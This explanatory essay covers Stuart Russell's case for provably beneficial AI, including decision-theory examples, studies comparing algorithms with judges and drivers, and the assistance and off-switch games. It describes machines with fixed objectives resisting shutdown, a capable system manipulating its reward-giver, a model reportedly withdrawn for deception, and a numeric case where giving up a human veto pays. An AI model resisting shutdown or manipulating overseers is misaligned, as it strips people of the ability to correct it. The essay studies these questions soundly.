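# Can advanced AI be built to be provably beneficial and robust to human error?

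## What "provably beneficial" and "human error" mean

Provably beneficial artificial intelligence is the research aim of building AI systems that come with a mathematical argument, made before anyone switches them on, that people will be better off with them than without them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for it since the mid-2010s. Part of the difficulty lies in the machines, but part comes from people, who ask for things they turn out not to want, choose badly, press the wrong button and write flawed software. A guarantee that held only for people who did none of this would be of little use. The debate over whether the aim is achievable uses terms from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain.

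### Utility, belief and policy

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes a person prefers. For example, a traveller's check-in might close in 70 minutes. This traveller's utility function gives 10 to catching the flight with time for breakfast, 8 to catching it without breakfast, and −50 to missing it. Two roads lead to the airport. The back road always takes 60 minutes, which leaves no time for breakfast. The motorway takes 40 minutes on four days out of five and 90 minutes on the fifth, when there is a jam.

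Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the motorway that is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, and for the back road it is 8. A traveller who maximises expected utility therefore takes the back road, even though the motorway is quicker on most days. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) traces the averaging to Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century and the step from money to utility to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Whether all sensible preferences meet those conditions is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational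 Choice* (2022) lists four challenges: infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. Theorems about beneficial machines mostly leave these challenges out and assume that the person has a utility function.

When decisions come one after another, researchers often split utility into rewards, one for each step. In Russell's backgammon example, every move earns zero until the last, which earns between −192 and +192. The utility of a position halfway through the game is the reward a good player can expect from there on.

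The probabilities in these sums stand for degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who is 80% confident of a thing as having a degree of belief of 0.8 in it. A prior is a degree of belief held before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule updates it by multiplying the prior for each possibility by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a traffic app shows green on 95% of clear days and on 5% of jammed ones, and this morning it shows green. The jam gets 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the clear road gets 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the probability of a jam falls from 0.2 to 0.01/0.77, or about 0.013. The motorway's expected utility rises to about 9.2, which makes it the better road. Because the rule multiplies, a possibility with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever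 anyone later observes, and some of the guarantees depend on this.

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do based on what an agent has observed. For example, a driver might take the motorway if a traffic app shows green and the back road otherwise. In *provably optimal* results about machines that help people, both the person and the machine have policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's policy maps private preferences to actions, and the machine's policy maps the person's action, which is all the machine observes, to an action of its own.

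### The standard model and King Midas

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People supply a fixed objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. The objective may be a cost to minimise, a goal to reach or a reward to accumulate. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. The approach works well when the machine can do little. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview Russell gave that autumn, gives the example of a robot that can only roll around a laboratory. If it is told to go to the lift or fetch a visitor, people can foresee most of what it might do.

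A more capable machine is now in charge of the traveller's car, and its objective is to minimise average driving time. The motorway averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 minutes, compared with 60 for the back road, so the machine takes the motorway every time. The traveller misses one flight in five even though nothing has malfunctioned.

Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food, drink and family. Russell told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he was sure and suggested a magic word to turn only the few objects he really wanted into gold. On this view, a request is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth".

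The worry long predates Russell's work. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, illustrated it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) with other tales of magic that grants wishes literally. In one of them, W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also described how a bottle factory programmed to maximise output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started need to be certain that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

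Wiener explained that people can be unable to interfere with a machine because it acts so fast and irrevocably that they lack the data to step in before it has finished. Russell's later quotation of the sentence omits this reason. An off switch doesn't help if people learn too late that they needed to press it. Wiener had seen early signs of this in checkers programs, which could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

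It is less clear how well the standard model describes present systems. Large language models are first trained to imitate human text. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that this is worse than a fixed objective, since a system that imitates goal-driven people is likely to adopt their goals and pursue them for itself. Developers then train these models further with reinforcement learning, where a score serves as the objective, so the problem of a fixed objective returns. It also arises when people give the finished systems goals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on today's systems: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, compares a careless prompt to an advanced system with Midas's careless wish.

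### Proof, test and promise

A proof shows that a conclusion holds whenever its assumptions hold. In the traveller's case, if the probability of a jam is 0.2 and the utilities are 10 for a clear motorway, 8 for the back road and −50 for a jam, then the back road has the higher expected utility. But if jams in fact occur on only one day in fifty, the motorway's expected utility is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8, and the back road is the wrong choice. The proof is still valid, but the probability it assumes is wrong for this motorway.

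A test result records what happened in the cases tried. If a car drives 300 trips without an accident, we can say with 95% confidence that its true accident rate is below about 1%, provided that future trips resemble the tested ones. That is an assumption too, and a shaky one for a machine that moves into new surroundings or behaves differently when tested. Tests are strongest when they find a problem, because one serious finding is enough to stop a release, while a clean result doesn't rule out a failure in the next trial. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

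A promise offers less assurance than either. A company that pledges never to release a dangerous model has stated its intention, but the pledge is no evidence that the company can recognise such a model.

In a 2024 talk, Russell called for "formal mathematical guarantees" and for machines designed so that, if the builders do their job right, nobody needs to test them. Taken literally, that goes too far, because someone still has to check the assumptions against the world, and in the autumn 2026 interview Russell's own model was passenger aircraft, which must pass long trials before they get a safety certificate. According to Russell, engineers now routinely use proof to verify chip designs before production and critical software before deployment. In those cases they have a precise statement of what to prove. For AI, Russell told Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026), firms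 should have to prove that a system is safe and benefits people, but it is hard to say exactly what "safe" means, whereas for an aeroplane it is fairly easy.

"Beneficial" has a more precise definition. Russell's 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* calls a machine provably beneficial if the person's expected reward is higher with the machine available than without it, whatever the person's true reward function is. Russell asserts this only for simple cases and under "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". *If We Succeed* has a weaker version, in which the machine's value to the person is at least not negative. This is a weak requirement by itself, since a machine that never does anything meets it. It also depends on conditions about the machine's prior over what the person might want. One condition concerns the prior's support, the set of possibilities to which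 it gives a probability above zero. The machine can never learn preferences outside that set, because a probability of zero stays zero under the multiplication described earlier.

The definition is based on expected benefit, which is an average. A machine that brings a gain of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and a loss of 500 in the other has an expected benefit of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so it meets the definition despite the disastrous case. The definition also covers only one person, and Russell lists how to weigh several people's interests against each other as an open problem. The machine does not have to know exactly what people want, which Russell now calls an unattainable goal. It only has to leave the person better off, on average, than having no machine would.

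### Four kinds of human error

"Robust to human error" can mean quite different things, depending on the error.

A *misstated objective* is a goal a person gives the machine that differs from what the person wants. Midas and the owner of the bottle factory both made this error. It is hard to avoid even with care, because people can have preferences they cannot write down. Russell compares this to how English speakers "know" the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" but cannot state the acoustic rule that separates them.

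A *mistaken choice* is an action that serves a person's own preferences worse than another available action. Russell observes that when two people play chess, one usually loses, but not on purpose. A mistaken move harms the player and can also mislead a machine that is watching. If the machine takes every move as a sign of what the player wants, it will conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

In a *wrong order or shutdown*, a person tells the machine to do something harmful, or stops it when it was doing the right thing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argues that a responsible car would not offer its passenger an off switch at all. Wiener's case of the person who fails to press the switch in time also belongs here.

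A *faulty specification or model* is an error the designers make in the mathematics that the machine or the proof depends on. Wiener described a machine that learns to fight a war by playing a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. A model can also be wrong about how the machine relates to its environment. Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the reward signal as coming from outside the environment, but the person who gives the reward is inside it, and a capable machine could raise its score by manipulating that person. Theorems that assume an outside reward are still true, but they do not apply to this situation. The wrong jam probability in the airport example was a smaller error of this kind.

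For mistaken choices and wrong shutdowns there is a standard formula. A *noisily rational* person chooses better options more often than worse ones, and errs less often when more is at stake. If U(a) is the utility of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) ∝ exp(U(a)/β)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": work out the right-hand side for every option, then divide each result by their total. The number β measures how error-prone the person is. Near 0 it describes almost perfect choice, and when it is very large the choice is close to random. (Many papers write the formula with β multiplying the utility, which reverses its meaning.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the version with two options, in which a person either lets a machine carry out a plan of utility U or switches it off for a utility of 0. The probability of letting it proceed is then 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

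When the traveller is at the fork without the app, the back road is worth 8 and the motorway −2. The probability of choosing the better road depends only on β and the difference in value, which is 10. With β = 2, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−5)), or about 99.3%. It falls to 73% with β = 10 and to 52% with β = 100. If β stays at 2 but the options differ by only 1, as two airport cafés might, the traveller chooses the better one 62% of the time.

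The formula is convenient, but it can be wrong because it treats errors as random slips that become less likely as the stakes rise. Chess players make losing moves even when the stakes are highest, because they cannot see far enough ahead. The toddler cannot judge the driving at all. The designers could give the toddler a large β, but they would have to know to do so, and for which decisions.

Researchers have taken five main approaches to these errors. Russell and others would build machines that remain uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from people's behavior, an approach Russell summarizes in three principles. Others aim for corrigible machines, which accept correction, change or shutdown without resisting, whatever they have come to believe about people's preferences. A third group would let a machine act only when a small trusted program has checked a proof that the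 action is acceptable according to a mathematical model of the world. A fourth proposal is a cautious predictor, an AI without goals of its own that estimates the probability of harm so that people can block an action when the estimate is too high. Finally, many developers rely on training, testing and monitoring rather than proof.

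## Why machines may come to decide better than people

Each of these approaches has to cope with a machine that may judge many questions better than the people it serves. Russell writes on a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI* that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans (with an asterisk after "better") because they take more information into account and look further into the future.

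Computers have an obvious advantage in how much information they can take in. Russell noted in 2022 that language systems could process, in a few days, thousands of times more text than any person has ever read, though their grasp of it was still brittle at the time. Game programs look ahead by searching through possible sequences of moves, and with this method they beat the world champions Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and Ke Jie at Go in 2017. Russell extends the argument from games to decisions in general by asking what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. That question moves the burden of proof to the doubters, but it doesn't settle when machines will surpass people, or at what. Russell expects no single moment of overtaking, and machines have to be compared with people field by field, because their abilities are uneven.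 A search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, for example, and the reverse is true of a chess program.

### Formulas against experts

Long before machine learning, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting behaviour in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the example of Pennsylvania's parole board, which has to decide whether to release offenders who have served half of their maximum sentence. With the clinical method, someone reads the file, perhaps discusses the case with colleagues, and forms an opinion. With the mechanical method, an equation combines the facts, and everyone who applies it gets the same answer.

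Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that equations almost always predicted as well as experts or better. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies. But the equations' advantage was often small. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found equations about 10% more accurate on average. Equations were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as accurate as experts in much of the remainder.

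This supports Russell's conclusion, but for a reason that isn't on the slide. In the basic comparison, the equation uses the same facts as the expert, with no extra lookahead. It does better because it combines those facts the same way every time.

More facts don't always improve predictions, either. American courts have consulted a commercial risk score called COMPAS for more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables, yet according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. If chance largely determines what a defendant does next, a machine with 130 facts may predict it hardly any better than a person with five.

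### Bail decisions and unseen outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on predicting whether the defendant, if released, would return to court and commit no new crimes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make this prediction and compared it with the judges.

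The comparison is hard because the judges' own decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. When a judge jails someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this the selective labels problem. Suppose two defendants have identical files. The judge releases the one whose family has come to court and jails the one who has just threatened a bailiff. An algorithm that has only the files will learn from the first defendant's good behaviour that people with this file are safe, and will recommend releasing both.

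Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare crime among the remaining 80 with that among the strict judge's 80. The algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released, so every outcome the comparison needs is on record.

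In a broader simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Those figures are less certain because the simulated policy also releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. Judges may also have had different goals from the one the algorithm was designed for. A judge who cares especially about violent crime or racial inequality might accept a worse score on the algorithm's measure to reduce either.

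### Driverless cars

Comparing human and machine drivers takes less guesswork, because crashes can be counted for both. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers, on the same types of road and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, was 3.77. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so expected of human drivers. Waymo calculated this itself, and it raised the human benchmark to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

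To check the comparison another way, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read each of the companies' crash reports for *Rise of the machines* and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in which a person would, or might, have called, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

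In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The mileage figures come from Waymo itself because no national rule requires companies to report them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the cars did not use freeways during the study and often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Driving empty can hardly explain the 68% figure, though, because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

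The benchmark is also an average over all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. A car that never gets tired could beat this average without being better than a sober, attentive driver. This matters little for road safety, since drunk and drowsy drivers are on the road too, but it matters more for deciding whether an alert person should be able to overrule the car.

### When people have the last word

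If people and machines have different strengths, a team of the two ought to beat either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

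The teams did better than people working alone (0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (−0.23). Where the person was better than the AI, working together produced a gain over both (0.46). Where the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Two tasks from a single research project, with the same type of participants and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the pattern:

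| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Having the AI explain its answers or state how confident it was made no significant difference on average.

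The experiments ended in mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. If the pattern still holds, it is a problem for human oversight, because once AI overtakes people in a field, giving a person the final decision tends to make the results worse.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant did about 30 tasks in one session without being told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers had a condition with such feedback. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the teams tended to beat the better partner (0.30, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they clearly fell short of it (−0.31). None of the experiments varied the feedback deliberately, so something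 else about those studies could explain the difference. Still, people can plausibly learn when to overrule a machine if they find out afterwards who was right. That feedback is easy to provide for bird photographs but much harder for, say, a foreign-policy decision.

### Being better at making decisions and making better decisions

In all these experiments, the person and the machine had the same goal, a correct answer. Russell objects to relying on human-AI teams because a shared goal can't be taken for granted, and without one there is no team. He distinguishes systems that are "better at making decisions", which achieve whatever objective they have more fully, from systems that make better decisions, which leave people better off. The asterisk presumably marks this distinction. Even a machine that models the world accurately and optimises well may make choices that look "ineffably stupid"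 to an ordinary person if its objective is wrong.

The traveller's car, which minimises average driving time, shows how a machine can get better at meeting its objective without serving its user better. So far its drives have averaged 50 minutes and the traveller has missed one flight in five. With a perfect traffic forecast, the car takes the motorway on clear days and the back road on jammed ones. The average falls to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 minutes, and the traveller catches every flight. The extra skill has helped even though the objective is still wrong. If the car can also choose the departure time, it leaves at three in the morning for every flight, including evening ones, because the roads are empty then and the drive takes only 35 minutes. This reduces driving time by more than the forecast did, but leaves the traveller worse off. The first improvement was therefore poor evidence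 that the objective was sound.

The evidence for Russell's premise is strongest in fields where people agree on what success is and can check it. The rules of chess settle who won. In mathematics, where AI systems by late 2026 were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, a checking program can confirm a formal proof whoever or whatever wrote it, though it can't confirm that the theorem was worth proving. Driving is a mixed case. People agree that fewer injuries are better and can count them, but a crash rate doesn't measure how considerately a car treats other road users. Bail is more mixed still, because nobody sees what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and people disagree about how many extra months in jail would be justified to prevent one crime.

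Other fields have no agreed score. Russell's example is recommending medical treatments, where the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and hospitals are initially unknown to the machine. A machine may predict the effects of each treatment better than any doctor and still recommend the wrong one for a patient who would rather have six good months than two bad years.

The second half of Russell's premise, that machines will look further ahead, is hard to test. Outside games, the comparisons here concern outcomes that are known quickly, such as whether a crash happens or a defendant returns to court. A machine's advantage in foresight should be greatest for decisions whose effects take decades, but nobody can check in time whether that foresight was good.

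### What an override costs

As a machine gets better at deciding, people lose more by overruling it when it is right. But a more capable machine does more damage when its objective is wrong, so being able to overrule it also matters more.

The team experiments do not test whether human oversight protects people from an AI with the wrong goals. Participants who overruled the AI about a hotel review could lose accuracy, but the AI had no other goal for them to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile when the AI does not share human values, even if the team scores lower than the AI alone.

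How well an override protects people depends on whether they use it at the right moments. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 50% more common. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gives judges cover if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime. This gives judges a reason to agree with the algorithm whether or not it is right. IIHS warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, which wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the system too much.

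As an example with invented numbers, suppose 95% of a machine's proposals are good and would each give the person 10 units of benefit, while the other 5% come from a flaw in its objective and would each do 100 units of harm. A person with a veto stops half of the bad proposals and, by mistake, a fifth of the good ones. On average, the veto prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units of harm per proposal and loses 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9 units of benefit, so it is worth having.

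Now suppose the machine becomes ten times as powerful, so that a good proposal gains 100 and a bad one loses 1,000. Its plans are also harder to follow, so the person can no longer tell good from bad and stops 30% of each. Per proposal, the veto prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15 and blocks an average gain of 0.95 × 0.3 × 100 = 28.5, so the person would do better to give it up. If 10% of the proposals were bad instead of 5%, the veto would prevent a loss of 30 and block a gain of 27, and the person should keep it. Without the veto, that machine would do net harm, averaging 10 per proposal. The right choice depends on how often the machine's objective leads it to make bad proposals, and nobody can work that out from how skilfully it pursues the objective.

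## Machines that are uncertain about what people want

To address the problem of wrong objectives, Russell proposes building machines to serve people's preferences while being uncertain what those preferences are. These machines would not treat any stated objective as settled. They would have reasons to watch people, ask them questions and let them switch the machines off, because all of this would help them serve people's preferences.

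### The three principles

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, repeats three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The machine's information about human preferences comes ultimately from what people do.

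The first principle leaves the machine with no purpose of its own. In particular, Russell wrote in 2017, it has "no innate desire to protect itself". It also doesn't adopt the desires it observes. A household robot that sees its owner drink coffee every morning should learn to bring the owner coffee, not to want coffee itself. In the third principle, "what people do" includes speaking and reaching for an off switch, as well as shopping and voting.

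Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compares Russell's three principles with the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov published in 1942. The two sets have little in common beyond their number, because Asimov's laws are rules of conduct, while Russell's principles define the problem the machine is supposed to solve.

The main argument for Russell's three principles is that they make greater ability work in people's favour, because a more capable machine is better at finding out what people want. If developers instead give a capable machine a fixed objective and add rules to keep it from doing harm, the machine has a reason to get around any rule that stands in the way of the objective, and the more capable it is, the more ways it will find. Russell compares writing such rules to drafting tax law without loopholes when the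 tax evaders are superintelligent. Under the three principles, designers also don't have to trick the machine into doubting itself, because people can't fully write down their preferences and the machine's uncertainty about them is therefore accurate.

### When uncertainty about the goal makes no difference

It is not obvious that this kind of uncertainty should change anything. In an ordinary decision problem it doesn't.

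Suppose the car is uncertain why the traveller is going to the airport. There is a probability of one half that the traveller has a flight to catch, in which case the back road is worth 8 and the motorway −2, as before. Otherwise the traveller is collecting a friend who doesn't mind waiting, and the back road is worth 6 and the motorway 9. On average the back road is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 and the motorway 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 9 = 3.5, so the car takes the back road. A car that was certain the back road was worth 7 and the motorway 3.5 would do the same.

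In general, a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences acts as if it were certain of one reward function, the probability-weighted average of the possible ones. If θ stands for the unknown preferences and r(a; θ) for the reward of action a under them, the machine chooses the action with the highest Σ P(θ) r(a; θ), which is the average reward of a. This assumes that the machine can't learn anything more about the reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their paper on the off switch.

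The assumption fails if the car can ask. The traveller says "flight" or "friend", and the car takes the better road for each, which is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 on average. That is 1.5 more than the back road, so the car should ask unless the question itself lowers the reward by more than that. The second car has the same average reward function but is certain of it, so it gains nothing from the answer. The uncertain car can also benefit without the traveller saying anything, for example if the traveller loads a large suitcase and the car treats it as evidence about the trip.

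### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the three principles into a mathematical problem, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- a rule T(s′ | s, h, m), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the person does h and the machine does m in state s;
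- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward r(s, h, m; θ) for each θ in it;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step both see the state, act, observe what the other did, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, π_H for the person and π_M for the machine, with the highest value of

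J(π_H, π_M) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ]

where t counts the steps. The person's policy may depend on θ. The machine's may not, so it can depend on θ only through what the person does.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method, has a machine watch someone act and infer which reward function would explain the behaviour. It treats the person as an expert performing a task alone. In an assistance game, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, the person shares the payoff with the machine that is watching, and so has a reason to act in a way that informs it. The incentives to teach and to learn follow from the shared payoff, so nobody has to program them in.

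Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example about office supplies to prove that such teaching can be worth a sacrifice. The person's preference θ lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at first. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

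Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A machine that expects expert behaviour will infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the two items are worth only 1.00, but the machine infers that the preferences are balanced and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the machine's. In the solution to the game, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55) makes one of each, although for nearly all of them two of the same item would be worth more than the mixed pair.

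Uncertainty affects the machine's behaviour only while it can still learn more. In this example, it can learn nothing more after the person's move, so the averaging argument applies again and its best policy is to act on the average θ that remains.

The same thing happened in a larger simulation, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid where some places were worth more than others. An expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive one also visited the second-best area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had watched instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used. The robots learned most when they expected the person to make some mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and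 one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many preferences that have the same best route.

A robot can also learn what a person wants from what they don't do. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a robot has to work out which of two recipes its partner wants. If she wanted soup, she would have picked up the tomatoes, so when she reaches for something else, the robot prepares the other dish.

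### Why a machine would let people switch it off

Machines with fixed objectives have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave them a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The off-switch game is the smallest assistance game in which this reason can disappear.

The machine has a plan that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. It has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can show the person the plan and wait. If it waits, the person lets the plan go ahead with probability π(U), so waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options:

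Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Let G be the average benefit from the good cases, E[max(U, 0)], and let B be the average harm from the bad ones, E[max(−U, 0)]. Acting at once brings both, so it is worth G − B. Waiting brings only the benefit, so it is worth G. If acting is better than switching off, then Δ = G − (G − B) = B, which is the harm the person prevents. If switching off is better, then Δ = G, the benefit the machine would have lost by switching off. Either way, Δ is the smaller of G and B, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

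For example, let U be +40 with probability 0.7 and −60 with probability 0.3.

| The machine's choice | If U is +40 | If U is −60 | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 40 | 0 | 28 |

Here G is 28 and B is 18, so Δ is 18. The machine does better by leaving the switch working, even though it expects the plan to be good.

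The machine benefits from the information in the person's decision. Suppose that lightning, rather than a person, stops 30% of plans. As many plans go ahead as before, but lightning stops good and bad ones alike, so exposing the plan to it is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7. Acting at once is worth 10, so the machine should protect itself from the lightning. A designer who models the person as a random hazard will therefore build a machine that has reason to disable its switch.

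The game also contains a simple case of provable benefit. If the machine waits, the person receives U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Without the machine, the person would have received 0, so having it never leaves them worse off. This holds even if the machine's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they lead it to wait.

### Why perfect alignment is not the aim

In October 2026, after OpenAI had scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell gave an interview to The Information, which ran it under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Russell said of OpenAI's decision, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA's report of the interview, Russell considers it impossible to build a machine that is perfectly aligned with people, knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, though people suppose this is the only solution. Russell began using the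 term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. Russell also considers it a mistake to think that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

The remarks follow from the second principle, although the headline could be read as an admission of defeat. Russell's 2017 version of the principle already allowed that the machine might never become completely certain. That needn't matter in the off-switch game, because a machine that is very unsure of U can still bring the person an average of 28, as long as it waits. Certainty is the bigger problem. When the machine has no doubt about U, either G or B is zero, so Δ is zero too. Waiting then gains nothing, and the slightest disadvantage to waiting is enough to make the machine act alone. This does no harm if the machine is right about U, but if it is certain of something false, it has lost its reason to leave the switch alone just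 when people need it to do so.

The position has shifted a little. The 2016 paper, which Russell co-wrote, ended by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". The requirement in the 2026 remarks is weaker, but it is enough for the off-switch result.

### What the argument assumes

The result depends on the machine and the person having the same payoff. Economists have long studied a similar problem between employers and employees, who want different things to begin with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that machines are different because they have no desires except those that designers put in, so the only gap is one of information. That is true of the machine in the mathematical model, whose payoff is the person's by definition. It is much less clear for a neural network whose objective emerges from training, and the theorem can't establish that a given training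 method produces a machine that shares the person's payoff.

The person also has to be rational, because someone who stops good plans or lets bad ones through reduces Δ and can make it negative. They must also know both their own wishes and the effects of the plan. A farmer who would hate to have a poisoned well will still allow a plan to use a new fertiliser if they don't know it will poison the well.

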